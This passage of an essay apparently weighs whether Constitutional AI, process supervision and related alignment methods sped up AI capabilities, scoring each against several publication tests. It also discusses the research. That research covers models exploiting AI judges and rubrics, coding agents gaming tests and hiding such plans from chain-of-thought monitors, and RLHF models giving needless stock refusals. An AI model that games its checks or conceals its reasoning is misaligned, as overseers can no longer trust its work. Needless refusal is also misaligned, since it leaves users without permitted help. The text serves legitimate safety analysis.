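| Balance, by standard benchmarks | Cleared: human feedback rarely beat the true score in Atari games | No verdict: no general benchmarks before and after RLHF | Cleared: the average of eight tasks changed by −1.2 points without worked examples and +1.6 with them |
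| Balance, by usefulness | Flagged: people could teach backflips and other tasks that had no score | Flagged: 61 per cent preference, against 43 per cent for an imitating model ten times larger | Flagged: people preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion |
| Capabilities correlation | No verdict: each program learned only one task | No verdict: seven reward models, but no safety benchmark across finished models | No verdict: three sizes of GPT-3 are too few |
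| Replaceability | No verdict: the idea was five years old, but nobody had scaled it up | No verdict: others had similar methods, but few had the models and labour | No verdict: the known substitutes were worse, and rivals' plans were private |

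## Constitutional AI under the tests

RLHF usually requires tens of thousands of human comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model make some of these comparisons, judging answers by a short list of written principles. They worked at Anthropic, and many had helped build its RLHF assistant that April. The paper came out in December, about two weeks after ChatGPT, and its publication is the cut-off date here. MIRI's policy, the balance test and the six-month view of replaceability already existed by then, and the people behind them had not seen the technique's results, so Constitutional AI is a fairer trial of those tests than RLHF was.

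### How Constitutional AI works

The process starts with a model that developers have trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it will assist with almost anything. In the first stage, this model rewrites its own bad answers:

1. The model receives a prompt meant to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In the paper's example, it recommends an app.
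2. The researchers pick one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer accordingly. It replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer, and it now advises against the idea. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have four revisions.
4. They train a pretrained model to imitate the revisions, adding ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

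The second stage is RLHF with an AI doing some of the judging:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. Another language model reads both answers and a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Its probabilities for the two answers become the label, so a label can be 80 to 20 instead of a flat choice.
3. The researchers train a reward model on these labels together with human comparisons of helpfulness, and then use it for reinforcement learning.

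The AI made 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness and people made 135,296 of helpfulness, so about 57 per cent of the labels came from the AI. People supplied all the helpfulness labels, including those used to train the model that the process started from.

Some parts of the method mattered less than its name suggests. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised their answers without criticizing them first. Adding principles made the answers more varied but did not raise their harmlessness scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Paper Constitutional AI Harmlessness from AI Feedback* gave a likely explanation, which is that pretrained models already contain a lot of information about human values and this method uses more of it than RLHF does.

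### Results against RLHF

Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better answer at each step. Anthropic converted their choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A model that leads by *d* points should win this share of comparisons:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64 per cent of the time, as *Constitutional AI* (2023), a blog post that shares the paper's main title, explains. The paper shows the scores in charts. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate figures:

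| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness only | 145 | −50 |
| RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | 100 | 0 |
| Constitutional AI | 110 | 120 |

A model trained with Constitutional AI would win about 67 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 51 per cent on helpfulness against a model trained with RLHF for both goals. Against a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness only, it would win 73 per cent on harmlessness but 45 per cent on helpfulness. In *Claude's Constitution*, about its use of the method to train Claude, Anthropic said that the method can make a model both more helpful and more harmless than RLHF does, which fits the first comparison but not the second.

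The harmlessness scores also measure how evasive the answers are. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so the RLHF model often met sensitive questions with a stock refusal. For the new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the RLHF model lost points for refusals it had been trained to give. Those refusals harm nobody, so part of the 120-point gap reflects better conversation rather than less harm. On a separate scale of absolute harmfulness, both models improved during training.

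Too much training with Constitutional AI also made the model harsh towards users, or led it to answer most hostile prompts by telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Testing the less harmful model

"Constitutional AI" presents a less harmful model and a cheap source of training feedback that could serve any goal if somebody changed the principles. The tests may treat these two advances differently.

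For the model, the balance test is easy to apply. With helpfulness as the measure of capability, the safety gain over RLHF for both goals is 120 points and the capability gain is 10, so

$$D = 120 - 10\beta$$

Nobody had estimated the slope β for these scores, but *D* would be negative only if β exceeded 12. The model also passes the stricter standard, because a 10-point gain is barely noticeable. RLHF failed that standard when usefulness was the measure.

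The result is less certain if better conversation counts as usefulness. If half of the 120 points came from being less evasive, the safety gain would be 60 and the capability gain 70, which would fail the stricter standard. The paper's figures do not show the true split, and the researchers did not report any academic benchmarks that might have settled the matter.

Most of Anthropic's principles concern ethics, harm and courtesy, and helpfulness hardly changed. These results are some evidence for Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier advice to train models on lasting human values.

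### Testing the cheaper feedback

The price of a label is neither a safety score nor a capability score, so the balance test does not count it. Hendrycks and Mazeika did tell researchers to measure whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", which is a broader question than whether it has already done so. Anthropic did not run the experiment needed to answer it, which would have meant replacing the principles about harm with, say, principles about sound reasoning, training a second model and testing it on general tasks.

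The X-Risk Sheet does better because it includes questions about efficiency and about ways the work might speed up general capabilities. Bai and colleagues had already answered most of this in their discussion. They called their methods "very general" and suggested using them to change a model's style, tone or personality. They expected that a pretrained model could learn to be helpful and follow instructions without any human feedback. They also noted that AI feedback could "fully automate" the repeated updating of a reward model.

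"Constitutional AI" warns in its section on broader impacts that its methods make it easier to train malicious systems, especially since the first stage needs no reinforcement learning. It also warns that developers might release models that few people have observed closely. The section does not discuss faster progress in AI.

MIRI's default applies equally to both advances. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (MIRI, 2018) described many ideas near alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". Under that default, somebody would have had to argue for publication, and the Constitutional AI paper offers two benefits. People can read the principles but can't make sense of tens of thousands of human labels. AI judges might also help people supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided.

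All of "Constitutional AI" passes the test that judges research by its aim. The researchers wanted to use AI to supervise AI, stop evasive answers, make training goals transparent and save time when changing those goals. Saving time is an efficiency gain, but they wanted it to help control models.

The capabilities correlation can't be used to judge Constitutional AI because too few models had safety scores. In a related result from the paper, larger language models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless answer in 438 pairs, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human labels. AI judges would therefore improve with general progress in AI. That would help the method, but it doesn't show how the method affects capabilities.

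On the replaceability test, someone else would probably have combined the ideas in Constitutional AI before long. Bai and colleagues cite three earlier projects on self-criticism and written feedback as "very similar" to their first stage, and DeepMind had already divided harmlessness into separate rules for its chatbot Sparrow. But companies had at least as much reason as safety researchers to want cheaper labels, and nobody could tell which group would have waited longer for them without the paper, so it is unknown whether the net value is positive or negative.

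### Constitutional AI in "Core views"

Three months after the cut-off, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* listed Constitutional AI under alignment capabilities, not capabilities. This is in some tension with an earlier passage in the same document, where Anthropic warned that using advanced AI in AI research could create feedback loops and make the transition to powerful AI especially swift. Anthropic saw the beginnings of this in code-writing models and in "Constitutional AI reducing our dependence on human feedback".

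The two passages are compatible, because the categories are based on the aim of the research and the warning is about its effects. But Anthropic cited one of its own published alignment methods as an early example of the acceleration it hoped to avoid by withholding capabilities research. Someone looking for a capability externality would have learned more from the warning than from the category.

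The saving in human labour is also central to the argument that the method improves safety. Anthropic expected that people would be unable to give very capable systems enough accurate feedback, and so would need to "magnify a small amount of high-quality human supervision". Publishing only the principles would have made Claude's training more transparent, but it would not have given other safety researchers a way to magnify their supervision. Anthropic could not share that method without also sharing a way to produce feedback with less human labour.

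### AI feedback compared with human feedback

The 2022 paper left open whether AI labels were as good as human ones, because its reward model learned from both. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google, compared the two directly. They trained models on AI labels or human labels and had people evaluate the results:

| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
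|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the model before reinforcement learning | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to the model before reinforcement learning | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless conversation: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. For the third row, people rated each answer separately, without instructions to favour less evasive ones, so the result is cleaner evidence of reduced harm than Anthropic's Elo scores. The first two rows matter more for the externality because summarising and helpful conversation are general abilities. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

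They also had a model score its own answers from 1 to 10 and trained it on those scores. In helpful conversation, people preferred the trained model to the original 66 per cent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Constitutional AI had joked that Anthropic now only needed to use the improved model to improve the ratings, and it would be "ready to take off to the moon".

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, were more sceptical. Many developers first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with feedback from the stronger GPT-4. This often raised the model's win rate in comparisons by more than 10 percentage points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback came from using a stronger model.

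That is a good reason to doubt some reported gains from AI feedback. It is less reassuring about the most advanced models, because their developers have no stronger model to imitate. Google's experiment with self-scoring is closer to their situation.

AI labels have their own faults. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as biased but not very noisy, so an AI judge's mistakes pass consistently into the model it trains. It also reports that AI feedback sometimes made answers less correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a biased or overconfident judge can distort what a model learns, but accepts that AI feedback can match human feedback on some tasks at much lower cost.

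### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can reward models for mathematics and programming without a judge, because a program can check the answer or run the code. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that such checks do not exist for open-ended questions in fields like medicine and science. For those questions, developers have turned to rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one.

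*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, which is negative for faults, and *g* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for mentioning side effects and −2 for inventing a source. An answer that gives the right diagnosis, doesn't mention side effects and doesn't invent a source scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If it also invents a source, it scores 0.5.

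A rubric is like a constitution written for a single question. Anthropic's principles were about harm in general, but a rubric's criteria mostly reward correct and complete answers, so training on them improves general abilities.

Developers of very different systems now use this kind of reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent. An AI judge scores each prediction on five criteria, and for some of the data a program also checks the answer, which makes the judge harder to exploit. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) applies rubrics to document searches in financial services, where experts don't have time to label as many answers as reinforcement learning needs. Rubrics also help when answers can be checked. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation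 to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one project got better results from combining checkable rewards with rubrics than from either alone, and that another used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning that still reached the right answer in mathematics.

AI judging can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow complex instructions, using about 320 prompts, and the AI judge cost about $12 for the whole run. The model's average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell.

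It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Anthropic's paper. *RubricHub* (2026) presents rubrics as a way around the limits of checkable rewards, which came from a different line of research. Language models also became good enough to grade many kinds of work, and developers might well have used them as judges even without a paper on harmlessness.

### What the 2022 paper revealed

A careful reader in December 2022 could have predicted that developers would use AI judges for goals other than harmlessness, since Bai and colleagues said so. The reader could also have predicted that the labels would be cheap, that larger models would make better judges, and that models would learn to exploit the judges. In an early case of such exploitation, an over-trained model told everyone they were valued.

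The experiments had used AI labels only for harmlessness, so the quality of those labels for general tasks was still a guess. The paper gave no sign that checkable rewards would succeed and leave open-ended work as the obvious gap for AI judges to fill. It also offered no way to estimate how much faster AI would progress. It therefore supported a warning about the direction of the effect but not its size.

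### Verdicts on Constitutional AI

| Test | A less harmful model | A cheaper source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding by default | Flagged, unless somebody accepts the case for principles that anyone can read | Flagged, unless somebody accepts the case for supervising AI that people cannot check unaided |
| Aim of the research | Cleared: the researchers wanted a harmless assistant that was not evasive | Cleared: they wanted fewer human labels in order to supervise AI |
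| Balance, by standard benchmarks | No verdict: the paper reported none | No verdict: nobody had trained a model this way for a general goal |
| Balance, by usefulness | Cleared: about 10 points more helpful than RLHF for both goals, though part of the harmlessness gain may be usefulness | No verdict, for the same reason |
| X-Risk Sheet | Cleared: little change in any general goal | Flagged: efficiency is on the list, and the researchers called the method very general |
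| Capabilities correlation | No verdict: too few models with safety scores | No verdict: larger models judged better, but that does not measure the method's effect |
| Replaceability | No verdict: similar work existed, but the net value was unknown | No verdict: companies and safety researchers both had reason to want it |

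## Process supervision under the tests

In RLHF and Constitutional AI, a person or another model judges an answer as a whole. In process supervision, the judge marks each step of the reasoning that leads to the answer. DeepMind published the first thorough comparison with outcome supervision in November 2022, and OpenAI published a larger one on 31 May 2023. This section applies the tests as of 30 May 2023 and again as of 31 May, because OpenAI's results changed some of the verdicts.

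### A right answer with a wrong step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from school arithmetic. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? One of their models answered like this:

| Step | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
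|---|---|---|
| Three outings with two masks each make 6 masks a day | No mark | Right |
| "There are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | No mark | Wrong |
| Final answer: 12 | Right | Wrong, because it follows from a wrong step |

Under outcome supervision, a program compares 12 with the answer key and accepts the solution, so training makes this kind of reasoning more likely. Under process supervision, a person reads the solution and marks the second step as a mistake, so the model gets no credit for reaching 12 through faulty reasoning.

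Developers can use either kind of mark to train a reward model. An outcome-supervised reward model estimates the chance that a solution reaches the right answer, and a process-supervised one estimates the chance that each step is right. OpenAI multiplied the step estimates together to score a whole solution, so one low estimate is enough to give the solution a low score. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, but lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.08.

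### The argument that it is safer

Tyrion's masks are not much of a concern, but a more capable system could reach a good result by steps that people would object to if they saw them. "The spectrum", a section of the essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" (2022) by the research nonprofit Ought, sets out this argument at length.

People can trust a system because it has worked before or because they understand why each part should work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and modules well. A system trained on outcomes can be trusted only on its track record. Its developers also have to use an imperfect measure of success, and a capable enough system may find it easier to tamper with the measure than to do the job. Ought gives compromised sensors and corrupted institutions as examples. If people reward only steps that they understand and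 approve of, the system gets no reward for tampering.

Anthropic made a similar case in March 2023, comparing outcome-based training to trial and error and process-based training to lessons from a coach. It argued that with process-based training, experts would continue to understand the steps a model takes, because somebody would have to justify each step to them. The model would earn no reward for succeeding in "inscrutable or pernicious ways", or for pursuing sub-goals such as deception and acquiring resources. Anthropic thought that training models only on process might be the simplest way to ease many of the problems with advanced AI.

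In 2022, Uesato and colleagues identified two weak points in the argument. The first is that people have to understand a task well enough to judge the steps. A program can optimise a computer chip's layout using measurements of area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. The second is that the steps a model writes down are not necessarily the reasoning it uses, especially where it might have an incentive to conceal that reasoning.

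Ought also expected process supervision to make AI more useful. Nobody can train a model on the outcomes of thirty-year forecasts, but people can judge the reasoning behind them now. Ought called this an improvement in "differential capabilities", because it would help with forecasting, policy and alignment research more than with tasks that give quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos.

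### November 2022: better steps, similar answers

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They counted how often it gave a wrong final answer and how often it reached a right one with at least one bad step. The second kind of error interested them for safety reasons because a check of the final answer would miss it.

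| Training | How they chose from 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On people's worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On final answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On people's worked solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On people's worked solutions | Process-supervised reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

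Showing the model people's worked solutions barely changed how often it got the right answer but made its steps much more reliable. This also took more work, since a worked solution contains hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) and a final answer contains only one to four.

The outcome-supervised reward model did surprisingly well at picking solutions with sound steps. Although it was trained only on final answers, its predictions matched people's marks for the steps 85 per cent of the time and its own training labels only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warned that the result may not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics, bad steps seldom lead to the right answer, but an assistant that manipulates its users may well get higher satisfaction ratings.

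The figures for bad steps are noisy. The 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 if both raters had to object and 31.7 if one objection was enough. The 11.4 per cent would be 4.8 or 18 by the same rules.

### May 2023: better answers too

OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), starting from a stronger model, GPT-4 before any RLHF, and using a harder set of mathematics problems, MATH. People marked far more steps this time, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. To make the most of the markers' time, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model had rated highly.

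The reward models then had to choose the best of many solutions to each new problem. With process supervision, the chosen solution was right for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. The researchers also tried 234 questions from recent American school examinations and competitions, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training:

| Questions | Outcome-supervised reward model | Process-supervised reward model | Majority vote |
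|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics competitions | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

This was not a clean comparison, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used identical solutions and replaced the human markers with their large reward model. Process supervision still gave better results, regardless of the amount of data. The researchers suggested that DeepMind had found little difference between the two methods because it had compared a small amount of process supervision with a large amount of outcome supervision.

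"Let's Verify Step by Step" reported that "process supervision in fact incurs a negative alignment tax" and expressed the hope that this would lead more developers to adopt the method. But the paper used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions. It deliberately left out the next step, which was to use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions.

OpenAI's evidence for the safety benefit was much weaker than its evidence for better answers. Lightman and colleagues scored the chosen solutions by their final answers. Unlike DeepMind, they did not report how many of those solutions contained a bad step. They argued that process supervision is "inherently safer" but did not measure whether it was. A commenter on a LessWrong post about OpenAI's announcement pointed out that the experiments were about capabilities and related to safety only by analogy.

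### The balance test

DeepMind's results allow a rough calculation of the safety gain that greater capability does not explain. Take right answers with a bad step as the safety measure and wrong final answers as the capability measure. Compared with training on final answers, training on worked solutions improved the first by 8.4 points and the second by 1.2. A straight line fitted to the study's ten trained versions has a slope of about 1.3, so

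$$D = 8.4 - 1.3 \times 1.2 \approx 6.8$$

The ten versions all come from one model, so their slope is only a stand-in for the trend among ordinary models. But *D* would stay positive with any slope below 7. The capability gain of 1.2 points is also small enough to meet the stricter standard. Process supervision therefore passes the test on 30 May 2023.

That verdict depends on comparing process supervision with outcome supervision. The untrained model, with five worked examples in its prompt, got 41.5 per cent of final answers wrong, so either kind of training nearly halved its errors. Compared with no training, then, process supervision had a large externality. Outcome supervision is the fairer comparison if developers would otherwise have used it, and several groups already were.

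A day later, the stricter standard gives the opposite result because process supervision raised the score on the new examinations by 9.1 points. The looser standard cannot be applied to OpenAI's paper because the paper has no safety measure to compare with that gain.

### Mathematics and the X-Risk Sheet

The X-Risk Sheet would have flagged a capabilities concern about process supervision before anyone trained a model. A one-page proposal would have received three ticks, at questions 11 to 13, because capabilities researchers had competed on GSM8K and MATH for more than a year, the aim was better reasoning, and few skills correlate with general ability in people as clearly as mathematics does. OpenAI's results add a fourth tick, at question 14, because the claimed safety benefit came with better performance.

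Hendrycks was also the lead author of the paper that introduced MATH, so Hendrycks and Mazeika would hardly have overlooked the point.

The ticks mostly reflect the use of mathematics, though, and only partly process supervision. DeepMind chose GSM8K because it came with written reasoning and allowed a clean comparison. Studying how to supervise reasoning requires a task that involves reasoning, and most such tasks interest capabilities researchers too. The sheet would therefore flag nearly all research of this kind, including a method that made the steps easier to follow without changing the answers, which is close to what happened in DeepMind's first comparison.

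### The remaining tests

MIRI's default flags the work in both 2022 and 2023, unless someone accepts a specific benefit of publishing it. The benefit in 2022 was catching mistakes that a check of the answer would miss. In 2023 OpenAI added that a method which improves performance is more likely to spread. That argument is awkward to make to someone worried about capability externalities, because the improved performance is itself the externality.

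The work passes Anthropic's rule at the first date. Uesato and colleagues gave safety reasons for counting bad steps, and Anthropic included learning from processes in its list of current safety research. OpenAI's aims were more mixed. Its announcement opened with "a new state-of-the-art in mathematical problem solving" and discussed alignment afterwards, and its paper described the large experiment as an attempt to advance the state of the art. As with the 2017 paper on human feedback, the rule does not settle which aim counts.

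DeepMind's ten versions of one model give some evidence about the capabilities correlation, but too little to settle it. Ranking the versions by bad steps and by wrong answers gives a Spearman correlation of 0.82, so the versions that answered better mostly reasoned better too. This suggests that general progress would have fixed many of the bad steps anyway, at least in school arithmetic.

On replaceability, the two papers appeared six months apart, but this may not support the six-month view, because OpenAI's researchers followed DeepMind's method closely and might not have done the same work without it. Ought thought in 2022 that both laboratories leaned towards supervising outcomes, even where that worked worse. OpenAI also released its 800,000 marks publicly, which spared both companies and safety researchers the expense of collecting their own, so the net value was as unclear as it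 had been for RLHF and Constitutional AI.

### Why DeepSeek did without it

By the end of 2023, researchers who study how to improve already-trained models counted process supervision among the available methods. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) credits it with improving performance by about 8 per cent over outcome supervision. Anyone who had flagged the method in May as likely to advance capabilities could have cited this figure as support.

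However, the big advance in reasoning came from outcome supervision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared each final answer with the correct one or, for code, ran a set of tests, and nobody marked the steps. The training then rewarded each answer according to how far its score was above or below the average for that question. If 4 of the 16 were right, and leaving aside a reward for correct layout, each right answer got about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

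DeepSeek had tried process reward models in the early stages and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. People can't mark enough of them, and models may not mark them well enough.
- A model under training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates everything else.

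DeepSeek accepted that process reward models are good at choosing between finished answers, which is all that OpenAI had shown. The two findings are compatible, but OpenAI's result was weaker evidence about training than its claim of a negative alignment tax suggested. DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit a model's performance. If so, requiring a model to follow them would impose a positive alignment tax.

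DeepSeek trained a model only on outcomes, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain. This fits an earlier prediction by both Ought and DeepMind that training on outcomes would make systems harder to understand. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the reasoning became more readable and performance fell slightly.

OpenAI's paper also helped DeepSeek in a way that none of the tests would have detected. Lightman and colleagues had used most of the MATH problems for training and kept 500 for testing. Those 500 became a standard benchmark, MATH-500, which DeepSeek used to measure its reasoning model. The model scored 97.3 per cent.

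### Step checking in 2025 and 2026

Rewarding only final answers means that lucky guesses count as successes, as Tyrion's masks illustrate. *PRIME* (2026) compared ordinary training on final answers with training that also required sound reasoning, as judged by a larger model. The extra check raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent for one with 14 billion. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) likewise reports that combining the two rewards worked best, though it used only single training runs of a very small model.

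A proof has no short final answer to compare with a key, so the checker has to read the steps. *Hard2Verify* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this, in which mathematicians marked every step of the models' solutions. DeepSeek itself went back to checking reasoning with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), training one model to find faults in proofs and rewarding another for proofs that held up. The researchers used a further check to catch faults that the first model had invented. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes process reward models for reasoning about images and for agents that work over many turns.

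DeepSeek's objections still apply. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) observes that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only outcomes, and that the scores from process reward models are often noisy. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that these models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Models under training also still exploit process reward models, so *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on them as the main reward. The experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) suggest that the kind of error a checker makes matters, since models exploited checkers that were too lenient, while checkers that were too strict only weakened the training. The largest model trained in those experiments had only 4 billion parameters.

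The flag was right about the direction of the effect. Checking steps makes models better at mathematics, and developers use it for that. The gains look modest next to what DeepSeek got from checking final answers alone, but companies with the strongest models keep their methods secret and may use step checking more than outsiders know.

People have also largely stopped marking the steps themselves. Later researchers inferred each step's mark from whether a solution eventually succeeded, and *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its marks from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These marks are cheaper than human ones, and Lean's are also stricter. But the safety argument was that people would understand and approve each step. Without human marking, the capability benefit remains, but it is much less clear that the safety benefit does.

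### Reading a model's reasoning without training on it

In July 2025, a large group of safety researchers gave a reason to think that process supervision might even make models less safe. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a second AI system can read this text for signs of bad intentions. Models that cheat on a task often write that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

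This works partly because training only on outcomes gives the model no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. Suppose a coding agent writes that the tests only look for a certain file, so it will create an empty one. A monitor can catch that. If developers penalise the sentence, the agent may learn to create the empty file without writing its plan down, leaving the monitor nothing to find.

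On this view, the direct pressure on reasoning that Ought and Anthropic valued makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Some people have been on both sides of the question. Bowen Baker co-wrote both OpenAI's 2023 paper and the 2025 warning, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, endorsed the warning.

Korbak and colleagues left open whether developers should use process supervision. They thought it might lead models to reason in safer ways and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. If it improved alignment dramatically and made monitoring only slightly harder, they would accept its use. They called for more research to measure both effects.

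The objection also applies more strongly to rewards for harmless-looking thoughts, which give a model a reason to hide its intentions, than to rewards for valid algebra, which give it little reason to do so. DeepSeek gave up process reward models for mathematics but did reward harmless-looking thoughts. Its safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while its helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary so as to interfere less with the reasoning.

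Avoiding process supervision doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either. Korbak and colleagues warn that the reasoning of a model trained heavily on outcomes may drift away from ordinary language. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that rewarding the wrong thing can make reasoning harder to monitor, and that developers may accidentally let the reasoning affect the grading. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores for how readable the reasoning is and how much of it is written out. It advises developers not to train on those scores, since a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.

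None of this evidence existed in May 2023, so it cannot change the verdicts. A careful reader could have anticipated part of it from DeepMind's warning that written steps may not be a model's real reasoning. But the tests, as written, check for harm from advancing capabilities and mostly assume the safety benefit. Only the balance test requires anyone to measure that benefit, and OpenAI did not measure it in its paper.

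### Verdicts on process supervision

The balance test uses the stricter standard, with final answers in mathematics as the measure of capability.

| Test | 30 May 2023 | 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding by default | Flagged, unless somebody accepts the case for catching mistakes that a check of the answer misses | Flagged, unless somebody accepts that better performance will spread a safer method |
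| Aim of the research | Cleared: DeepMind gave safety reasons, and Anthropic listed the approach as safety research | No verdict: OpenAI aimed at both alignment and a record in mathematics |
| Balance | Cleared: 1.2 points fewer wrong answers than outcome supervision, and 8.4 points fewer right answers with a bad step | Flagged: 9.1 points better on new examinations, with no measure of safety |
| X-Risk Sheet | Flagged: three ticks, mostly because the task was mathematics | Flagged: four ticks |
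| Capabilities correlation | No verdict: a correlation of 0.82, but only among versions of one model | No verdict: no new safety scores |
| Replaceability | No verdict: several groups had similar ideas, but the net value was unknown | No verdict: the released marks helped companies and safety researchers alike |

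## The same tests on interpretability and debate

Many developers adopted RLHF, Constitutional AI and process supervision, so the effects of these techniques are relatively easy to trace. Their wide adoption also makes them a poor check on the tests, because a rule that flags every project would have flagged all three, even though it does not separate harmful projects from harmless ones. Interpretability and debate are a better check because neither has had an obvious large effect on AI progress.

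### False alarms and misses

A false alarm happens when a test flags research that turns out to have no serious capability externality, and a miss happens when it clears research that does have one. Anyone who studies only techniques with large externalities can find misses but never false alarms.

Suppose researchers propose 20 safety projects, and 3 of them would seriously speed up AI. The table compares three invented rules:

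| Rule | Real cases flagged | Misses | False alarms | Harmless projects cleared | Share of warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 3 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 85% |
| Broad rule | 3 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 75% |
| Narrow rule | 2 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 50% |

The broad rule flags all 3 dangerous projects but also 9 of the 17 harmless ones, so 9 of its 12 warnings are wrong. It would still have a perfect record on a list of famous techniques. Most of its warnings are wrong because harmless projects are so common. If 10 of the 20 projects were dangerous and the rule flagged the same share of harmless ones, only about a third of its warnings would be wrong.

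Whether the broad rule is worth using depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose dropping a harmless project loses one unit of safety progress, and going ahead with a dangerous one does *c* units of net harm. The broad rule's errors add up to 9 units of harm and the narrow rule's to 2 + *c*, so the broad rule is better only if *c* is more than 7. MIRI would presumably have put *c* far above that.

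Research does pass some of the real tests. For example, adversarial training and much of anomaly detection pass the balance test, although Hendrycks and Mazeika chose those examples.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside a network, sometimes down to individual components. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) asks whether such findings might help capabilities more than alignment. A finding could improve a network directly, inspire a better one, or help developers check more quickly what a model has learned in training. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where an attempt to make a network more interpretable had made it more capable, but they knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability research had been a core motivation.

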